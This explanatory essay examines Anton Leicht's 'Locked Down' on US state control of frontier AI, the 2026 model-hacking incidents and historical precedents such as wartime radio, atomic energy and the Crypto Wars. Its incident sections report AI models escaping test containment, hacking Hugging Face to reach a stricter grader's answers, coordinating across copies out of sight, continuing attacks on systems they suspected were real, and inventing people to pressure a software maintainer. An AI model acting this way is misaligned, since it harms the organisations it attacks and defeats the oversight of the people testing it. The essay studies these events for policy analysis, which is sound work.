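# Anton Leicht's essay "Locked Down" on US government control of frontier AI

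## What does "Locked Down" argue?

Anton Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, from early August 2026, predicts that the US government will take control of frontier models, the AI models at or near the level of the most advanced of their time, as states have done with earlier technologies of military value. Leicht thinks that no one can prevent this and that the dangers behind it are real. He thinks it is still undecided who will hold that control, and he wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside experts to have a share of it before the intelligence agencies and the White House hold it alone.

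Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies the political economy of AI. He previously worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht* page, and he has submitted a doctoral dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. He wrote the essay for his weekly blog, *Threading the Needle*. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing new models but gave no details of it, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Leicht writes that the refusal to give details came "yesterday", and he takes this as one more move towards secret rules on who gets the best AI.

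### How he came to the subject

Leicht had been working toward this argument since the spring. In *Cut Off*, published on 13 May 2026, he argued that access to frontier models would soon be scarce and selective. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had just restricted Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a short list of mostly large US firms, and OpenAI had limited its own cybersecurity model in a similar way. Leicht saw three pressures behind this. Companies feared misuse and copying. They were also short of chips, and every extra user of a frontier model takes up chips, whereas an extra software licence costs its seller almost nothing. And once the US government had some control over access, it would probably use it as leverage in trade and diplomacy. He described an order of access in which US security agencies would see a new model first, followed by trusted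 American companies, then vetted firms elsewhere, and finally the general public, through restricted products.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht considered the same trend's effects abroad, asking what a lasting lag would do to countries that build no frontier AI. *Locked Down* turns to domestic politics and asks who in Washington decides. The role of computing power in his argument also changes between May and August. *Cut Off* treats the shortage of chips as a reason access will shrink, while *Locked Down* argues that the concentration of chips in large data centres makes government control enforceable.

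### What he means by securitisation

Leicht calls this process securitisation, by which he means treating a matter as one of national security, so that exceptional state control of it comes to seem justified. He has admitted that he uses the word loosely. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), he described a spectrum with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production somewhere in the middle and the internet near the other end. AI moves along this spectrum whenever its capabilities, or decisions about developing and distributing them, pass from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment.

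The academic term is narrower. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School. Someone declares that a thing threatens the survival of a state, a society or something else worth protecting, an audience accepts the claim, and that acceptance permits emergency measures outside ordinary politics. The political theorist Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, adds that the moral question becomes pressing when most reasonable people would reject the measures in normal times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the concept to US policy by analysing twenty-five speech acts for language that frames AI as a security issue.

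Leicht's broader use of "securitisation" makes his forecast easier to fulfil than the academic word would suggest. If OpenAI quietly agreed with an agency to delay a launch by two weeks, he would count that as securitisation, even though nobody had proclaimed an emergency or broken a rule. A strict follower of the 1998 book probably would not. The Copenhagen School mainly studies how people construct threats, whereas Floyd holds that only a real threat can justify exceptional measures. Leicht is closer to Floyd here, because he insists that the threats from AI are real and that taking them seriously is good.

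### The argument, step by step

The essay moves quickly and mixes history with satire, but its reasoning comes down to five steps.

1. **States absorb technologies that threaten their monopoly on violence.** Early nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and modern ones took hold of tanks, missiles, surveillance and supercomputers. Leicht allows for exceptions. The printing press spread because no political structure of the time was strong enough to prevent it, and governments lost the "Crypto Wars" over encryption because the technology slipped through their hands.
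2. **Frontier AI now poses such a threat.** Leicht points to models that have attacked outside computer systems during tests, and he expects the danger to reach biology as developers turn to the life sciences. He also expects it to reach more people, because abilities that only a few companies have today will later turn up in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (He calls them "open-source".)
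3. **Officials will not accept the assurances companies can give.** Companies can offer probabilities and delays. An intelligence official or a frightened politician wants more than that.
4. **AI depends on infrastructure that a government can control.** It needs chips, large data centres and nervous investors. The dependence runs both ways: the government needs the leading companies for its strategic edge and for the stock market, and the companies will put up with a good deal of control to stay in the race.
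5. **So control will grow, and it may entrench itself.** A government that commands the best models and the chips can use AI to watch rival developers, widen its lead and monitor who uses advanced hardware. Nobody could stop other people printing pamphlets by printing more pamphlets. Leicht makes this last step conditional on AI becoming truly powerful.

Much of the argument depends on its third step, in which Leicht imagines the questions a security official would ask. The official starts with open-weight models and asks whether anyone who downloads one can simply retrain it to remove the guardrails. The official then asks about models that stay on a company's own servers. If outsiders can query the model, can they distil it, that is, train another model on its answers to copy its abilities? If every paying customer can use it, will one of them find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model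 to do what its safeguards should prevent? If it runs in a badly guarded data centre, will someone steal it? Leicht calls all of these questions fair. Each is a reason to restrict a form of access that the industry now takes for granted, so he expects the restrictions to spread well beyond open-weight models.

Leicht's own best example only partly supports his claim that officials won't tolerate probabilistic assurances. The administration eventually accepted the release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after long negotiations over its classifiers. In a conversation for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht explained that the system recognises a dangerous request and refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. This lowers the odds of misuse without ruling it out, so officials had settled for a probabilistic assurance. Leicht replies that the approach can never work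 for open-weight models, because users can train such guardrails out. That is a strong point about open-weight models, but his claim remains weaker for models that companies keep on their own servers.

### Three stages of control

Leicht divides the process into an early, a middle and a late game. The early game is already under way. Officials have no statute, so they tell developers they want a say, and the developers go along, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. Leicht notes that the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos, and that OpenAI held back a series of models on request. When officials felt left out over Fable 5, they imposed export controls that took the model off the market. He concludes that no sane developer will again release a frontier model without asking.

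In the middle game, these habits become procedure. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, has the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which models raise security concerns, and it sets up voluntary early access for the government. Leicht is less concerned with the order's wording than with the opportunity it gives officials. With about four weeks of early access to a new model, they will find something worrying in it, and they can slow its release without forbidding it, by prolonging tests or returning calls a few days late. Open-weight models instead face tighter procurement rules, quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host them, and steady talk of risk. Hawks benefit because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

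Leicht deliberately says little about the late game because he doesn't want to make its harshest versions more likely by describing them. Instead, he invites readers to spend an afternoon with the US arms-export rules, the general export-control rules and the Defense Production Act, and to work out how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into a "quasi-governmental body".

Control ratchets up from one stage to the next. An incident frightens officials, who overreach. Critics then force a partial retreat, but some of the restriction stays. Different departments do this for different reasons, one over distillation, another over misuse or theft, so no one ever has to decide on the policy as a whole. Who acts depends largely on chance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, became involved because banks worried about cyberattacks. Leicht told ChinaTalk that a government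 that had built up no expertise beforehand was likely to overreact. He also expects little resistance from the industry. Anthropic, which he considers the leading developer, is itself security-minded, and the libertarians who would otherwise fight nationalisation hardest dislike the company. The result would be lockdown, in which the state decides who may build, host, release and use the most capable AI. Cloud companies would have to ask the government before hosting a model, developers before releasing one and multinationals before exporting its parameters. The government would often refuse, and its decisions would be hard to predict.

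### Optimistic fatalism

Leicht mentions two more provocative essays he could have written. As a libertarian, he would have rejected securitisation outright and defended powerful AI for everyone, whatever the danger. As a security hawk, he would have called tight state control the obvious end point and said that anyone who objects has failed to grasp how powerful AI will become. He can't bring himself to write either and calls his own position "optimistic fatalism". He is fatalistic because, much like the hawk, he thinks control will come, given that the state is strong and the risks are real. He is optimistic because he believes security measures can distribute some power as well as concentrate it.

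This is a marked change from March 2025, when Leicht argued that securitisation was not inevitable. He cited the commercial success of American AI companies, the cost of a government takeover, and a Republican coalition whose technology wing wanted the state to keep out. He allowed that an external shock could outweigh these factors, and the events of 2026 look like such a shock. But he warned in 2025 that confident predictions of securitisation help to bring it about, since companies and policy groups rush to adapt to a future they believe is settled. That warning also applies to *Locked Down*, because a widely read analyst who tells Washington that control "will happen" gives opponents a reason to bargain over terms instead of resisting, which is roughly what he advises them to do.

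Leicht recommends a bargaining position with many small parts. He wants civilian bodies within the executive branch to stay involved, above all the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. He would protect whistleblowers and set up an investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence but does not regulate. He urges Congress to pass a minimal law soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, because he fears that a law written during a crisis would give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did. He hopes that independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers' safety under government recognition, will become better at testing models than the NSA. He suggests that defenders of open-weight models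 pursue research into removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that retraining cannot easily restore them, along with tests to prove that the removal worked. He also asks people who follow AI closely to anticipate the next scare and have a milder remedy ready.

### Forecasts and values

Much of *Locked Down* is prediction, which can be checked against history, existing law and what officials have done since August. Leicht predicts that restrictions will accumulate, that developers will comply, that secrecy will shift decisions towards the intelligence agencies, and that a lockdown could last. It would count against these predictions if controls lapsed once a scare had passed, or if the government let a highly capable open-weight model spread freely.

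Other passages are value judgements, which no such record can settle. Leicht says he would tolerate much more misuse and hostile distillation if that let more of the world benefit from frontier AI. A reader who puts the danger of an engineered pathogen above the gains from wider access could accept all his forecasts and still welcome the lockdown. He also values public argument about AI risks for its own sake, and dreads a time when outsiders want to discuss a new model but everyone in the White House is in the Situation Room.

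Some of Leicht's apparent value judgments depend on facts about competence. After an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were asked to examine what had gone wrong. Leicht believes many people would feel much worse if an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" did the job. Whether the agencies deserve that description is an empirical question, and it matters because he hopes to build a coalition on shared distrust of them. People worried about AI safety suspect that the security state would sacrifice caution to deploy quickly, while enthusiasts for rapid progress suspect that it would suppress the benefits. Leicht thinks both are right. The two groups could still disagree about the remedy, since one wants closer scrutiny of new models and the other wants faster release.

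## What had AI systems done to alarm the government?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. In the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Leicht's essay treats these events together, but they probably alarmed the government at different times. Executive Order 14409, which set up early government access to some models, dates from 2 June, more than six weeks before the public heard of the first attack. Mythos's ability to exploit flaws on request is therefore a likelier reason for the order than the attacks models carried out unasked.

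### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the fault.

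The ability to find software flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people less interested in using them safely, and wanted the repairs done first. By October it had widened the scheme to let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

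On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to prepare for attacks by Mythos or similar models. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Leicht writes that worries among small banks drew Bessent into AI policy. Small banks may have pressed him later, but the warning in April came from Bessent and went to large banks.

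Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold its Mythos model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model widely. Hassett was already describing the company's own decision as an arrangement with the state. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have ordered it at the time. The same article mentions reports, within weeks of the launch, that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, even though access was limited to a short list of trusted users.

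### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards off and no direct connection to the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, got online, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

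Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026. An internal research model, never meant for release, caused most of the damage. Copies of it that should have worked alone left one another messages and divided up the work. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed. The break-in did not raise their scores. Many copies already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they had read about a stricter grader online and kept going. A few copies refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

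Leicht says the model acted "without instruction", which is half right. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. The company also missed chances to stop them. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what these meant. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in the tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It called the episode a "warning shot" and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tightened security.

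### More attacks come to light

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open even though Claude had been told there was none, so the models didn't need to break out.

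In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then recognised that the target was real and stopped. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious.

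The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, had its own incident in the last week of July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no harm from these actions, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

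Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI went public on 4 August. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been given internet access by mistake during a test at Irregular and had broken into a real website.

Leicht published his essay at about this time, so the cases that followed are a small test of his claim that things "keep going wrong". Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed to a configuration error. In September, after the Wall Street Journal had published the story, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test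 gone awry*, 2026). Google's delay suggests that the public record of such incidents depends a good deal on who chooses to investigate and disclose them.

### How far do faulty tests explain the incidents?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a calmer view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as failures of containment, and argues that the security basics of the past thirty years still determine who gets hurt. A good deal supports him. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) links Irregular to incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents at these four companies are not fully independent warnings, because much of the evidence comes from tests at that one supplier, whose connections nobody had checked properly.

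Anthropic at first said much the same. In July it described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's conduct. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do to a real target.

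AISI's findings support the same conclusion. Errors in some of its tasks led the agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which may have pushed them to try illegitimate ones. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, and OpenAI's models had no open connection that they could have used by accident. Faulty tests explain how most of these models reached strangers' computers, but do not explain well why the models carried on once they were there.

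Officials had little reason to find the faulty-test explanation comforting anyway. In a letter about the Meta case, Senator Blunt Rochester called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). These remedies are much narrower than the lockdown Leicht predicts, and they fit the evidence better. All these attacks happened inside tests, with safeguards reduced or missing, so controlling only the release of models would not have prevented them. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model the government temporarily took off the market, would have blocked its three main incidents.

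### Has the danger become broader?

Leicht calls the threats "broader" because he expects frontier abilities to spread, though he conceded in August that the world had not yet seen harm from this. There were early signs, however. In May, Google's threat researchers reported the first hacking group they had seen using an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw (Curry, *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*, 2026). In September, they described an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

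By autumn the evidence went beyond single cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Restrictions on open-weight models would not stop attackers from using resold access.

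The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but that organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had pointed earlier in November to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. By then, the tools had mostly made attacks faster and cheaper. This supports a modest version of Leicht's claim, but his stronger version, in which anyone can run something like Mythos at home, was still a forecast.

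Frontier models kept improving. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a step change after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). OpenAI had written in August that open models would "soon" match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI is right, defenders have little time to fix the flaws that the best models can now find.

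### Has it become deeper?

Leicht uses "deeper" to mean the move from hacking into biology. A system able to help cure diseases might also help design a pathogen. That is a reason to expect trouble, but the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 don't add evidence for it, because they all involved only computers. Skill at hacking also doesn't obviously carry over to biology. A model attacking a server gets a result within seconds and can try again thousands of times, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and may wait days for a result. A controlled comparison of what people can do in a laboratory with and without a model's help would settle the matter, but Leicht doesn't cite one when he makes the claim.

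The danger did grow, but in a way Leicht had not mentioned. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Mythos had found mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could patch. The new weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They had planned to adopt those standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that cryptography was not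 about to collapse.

Outsiders can do little to judge the finding for themselves, because the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The companies went to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government made its own announcement three days before theirs. There are good reasons to keep such a finding quiet while people replace the weak cryptography, but the secrecy also left a handful of companies and officials deciding what the public could know about a flaw in systems that everyone uses.

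## Have states usually taken control of powerful technologies?

Leicht's forecast depends heavily on his claim that states absorb technologies that threaten their monopoly on violence. The historical record is more mixed. Governments have often wanted some influence over inventions with an obvious military use, but they have struggled to keep strict control of anything that many companies could make and sell. Atomic energy is the main exception, and even there Congress allowed private companies into the field after eight years.

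### Weber's monopoly and private violence

The idea of a monopoly on violence comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. His definition concerns who may use force or permit others to use it, so a state can meet it even if private companies make rifles and citizens keep some at home.

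*Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson 1994) separates authority over the use of force from ownership of the means of using it. A modern state has both, since it owns its army and decides where to send it. A privateer was a private ship with private guns that a government had authorised to attack its enemies, so the government had authority over the use of force but didn't own the ship or its guns.

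Thomson's history also conflicts with Leicht's chronology, in which nation states disarmed their rivals "when they were first established". She finds that private violence dominated international affairs in the six centuries before 1900, largely because rulers had authorised it. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of her book, points out that privateers required no investment up front. Chartered merchant companies had armies and navies and governed territory, and at one time only three sovereigns held more land than the Hudson's Bay Company.

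Rulers turned against these arrangements when they backfired. Privateers tended to become pirates once a war ended, and some companies fought the states that had chartered them. Thomson describes the end of private violence abroad as the unintended result of many separate dealings between governments. States had begun to disarm rivals at home much earlier, but that also took long struggles, and rulers often granted property and political rights in exchange. Leicht is right about where the process ended, but it took centuries, and for much of that time governments licensed private force because they found it useful. The "public-private partnership in all but name" that he sees between Washington and the AI companies looks at least as much like privateering as like disarmament.

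### Radio, the atom, patents and supercomputers

The US Navy took over radio outright in the First World War. A 1912 law allowed the president to close private stations or use them for the government in wartime. On 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war on Germany, the Navy took control of all private stations (Howeth 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). It ran 53 stations and shut down virtually all the others, according to the magazine Reason. Private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver (White, *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*).

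Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to make this permanent. He argued that rival operators interfered with one another's signals and that the government should hold the stations before war threatened. He also feared British influence, because the largest American operator was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. During the war the Navy bought most of the coastal stations without Congress's consent, and in December 1918 Daniels asked Congress for a permanent monopoly. Congressmen resented having to approve a purchase he had already made. Marconi and many radio engineers lobbied against him, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill, and the stations' owners got them back on 1 March 1920. By then most naval officials had switched to supporting a strong American-owned company, which became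 the Radio Corporation of America.

The takeover lasted just under three years. President Wilson's seizure of every telephone and telegraph system in July 1918, described in Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*, lasted about one year. Federal licensing of radio stations continued, but its everyday purpose was to stop them from interfering with one another's signals.

Control of atomic energy went much further. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and related technical information. The act also barred Americans from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. A second act in 1954 let companies build and own reactors under federal licence, and from 1964 they could own the fuel as well.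 The state kept control of weapons, and reactors still need a licence.

Domestic control of the atom has therefore lasted eighty years, though in a looser form than Congress first chose. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strong as the project's would leave rival AI teams close behind. Governments did better at limiting how many countries built the bomb. President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever had the weapon, including South Africa, which gave it up. He attributes much of this to governments tracking physical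 things, such as fissile material, tests and missiles. Governments also guarded the knowledge, but they could not recover secrets that had leaked.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it indefinitely, and in recent years more than 5,000 have been in force at a time. This control is durable and the public hardly notices it, which fits Leicht's argument. But each order covers only one invention, and the Act only reaches people who apply for a patent. In 1978 the government imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it within months, after he and his university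 protested.

Supercomputers are Leicht's weakest example. American companies kept designing and selling them, and universities and oil companies bought them. The government mostly restricted foreign sales, in coordination with Japan, the only other major producer. In the 1980s, the US government refused to let India buy the powerful Cray machine that India wanted and approved a weaker one for weather forecasting. India responded by building its own, which was running by 1991.

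Ordinary chips then caught up with the export limits. In 1995 the US required a licence to sell military buyers in countries such as China and Russia any computer that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. In 1999 Apple joked about the rules in an advertisement that showed its new desktop computer surrounded by tanks. By 2002 the US had raised the threshold for those countries to 190,000 million, because so many commercial machines had passed the old one. Officials kept the fastest machines under control, but the speed needed to count as a supercomputer kept rising.

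### Technologies that stayed in private hands

Leicht's view that no one was strong enough to stop the printing press fits the Holy Roman Empire fairly well. The emperor banned Martin Luther's books in 1521, but the ruler of Saxony protected Luther, and printers could move to a friendlier town. Authorities there did try to control printing, however. In the 1480s the Archbishop of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, required scholars to approve translated books before they were printed.

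England controlled printing much more tightly, though imperfectly, for more than a century. From 1557 a London guild, the Stationers' Company, had a near-monopoly on printing and could search for illegal presses. The system broke down during the civil war, but a law of 1662 required a licence before publication and capped the number of master printers. Illegal pamphlets circulated despite these controls. Parliament let licensing lapse in 1695, and complaints about the guild's monopoly and the trouble it caused the book trade were a major reason.

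The internet went in the opposite direction. The Defense Department paid for the early research, and other federal agencies built or funded much of the network. In 1995 the National Science Foundation stopped funding its main trunk network and let private companies take over. Vermeer notes that this handover was easy because early developers saw no overt danger to national security. The government later regretted some of what it had given away. When it asked the engineers who maintain the internet's standards to make lawful wiretapping easier, they refused. It regained some influence through cables and other equipment, but by then private bodies were setting the technical rules.

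No American government tried to stop citizens from owning personal computers, although Cold War rules restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Civilian drones are a harder case for Leicht because their military value is plain. Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from models sold to hobbyists. Americans can still buy drones and keep them at home, but the US makes owners register most of them and limits where they may fly. Its newer restrictions mainly target Chinese manufacturers.

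Genetic engineering shows that scientists can restrain a technology without the state forcing them to. In the 1970s leading biologists voluntarily halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, fearing that a modified microbe might cause cancer. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed on conditions for resuming the work, which the government then adopted as guidelines. Vermeer thinks this worked because the field was small and its members agreed about the risk. A similar appeal over gene-edited embryos did not stop a Chinese scientist from producing the first edited babies in 2018.

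### The Crypto Wars

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments had the best methods almost to themselves. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will open it, so two people can communicate secretly without having met. According to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, American businesses had just begun to see how valuable networked computers might be to them, and they needed this kind of secure communication.

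The NSA feared that cryptography research would threaten its ability to read foreign messages, so it tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding it, and failed. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on the subject would break arms-export rules. The story reached the press, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with academics, who accepted that it had good reason to review some of their work. Vermeer counts this as a success for control, though it depended on both sides agreeing.

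For most of the next two decades the government relied on export controls. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how it classed encryption as a munition and, by 1994, usually refused to license software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus often had to make weaker versions for foreign customers. Others could not afford to maintain two versions and sold the weak one at home too, so the export rules also weakened security inside the US.

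In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Engineers, companies and privacy groups from the left and right opposed it. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could disable police access and keep the encryption, which ended the plan for the chip. The administration then offered software companies looser export limits if they would deposit their customers' keys with approved private agents. The companies refused, and in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow.

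Meanwhile, individual programmers were testing the export rules. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn learned that he could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but not a disk containing the same code. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because his free encryption program, PGP, had reached foreign users over the internet, then dropped the matter. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after finding that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing his own encryption program online. In April 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before they could decide it. Karn had lost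 his own case, so the law remained unsettled.

The government had begun to loosen its export controls on encryption in 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop nearly all export limits on retail encryption products, and it issued the new rules on 14 January 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe the rules as the outcome of a long struggle with the computer industry, which considered them a victory. But Rachel Chalmers reported at the time that sellers still had to pass a one-time technical review and tell the government who their buyers were, and that they could not sell to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

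### Was encryption too hard to grasp?

Leicht is partly right that the technology itself made encryption hard to control. Anyone could upload an encryption program or type one in from a book, and Vermeer concludes that the people who most worried the security agencies could get strong encryption anyway.

But an encryption algorithm was nearly as easy to copy in 1980 as in 1999, and the controls lasted throughout. They probably did slow the spread of strong encryption in everyday products. The cost of keeping them rose steeply in the 1990s, as banks, hospitals and online shops wanted secure connections and foreign companies sold products that American ones could not. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the controls would cost the US between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute was arguing for their repeal, so its figures need some caution, but Kehl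 and colleagues show that the industry's complaints had reached Congress well before 1998. As early as 1969, Congress had recommended in legislation that officials consider whether buyers could get the same goods from foreign suppliers, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

The internet was making copying easier in the same years, so nobody can fully separate the causes. The timing still suggests that the government gave way mainly because of industry pressure and foreign competition, with the courts adding to the pressure. The controls also did lasting damage to security. Engineers had built the weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, and Vermeer notes that in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use.

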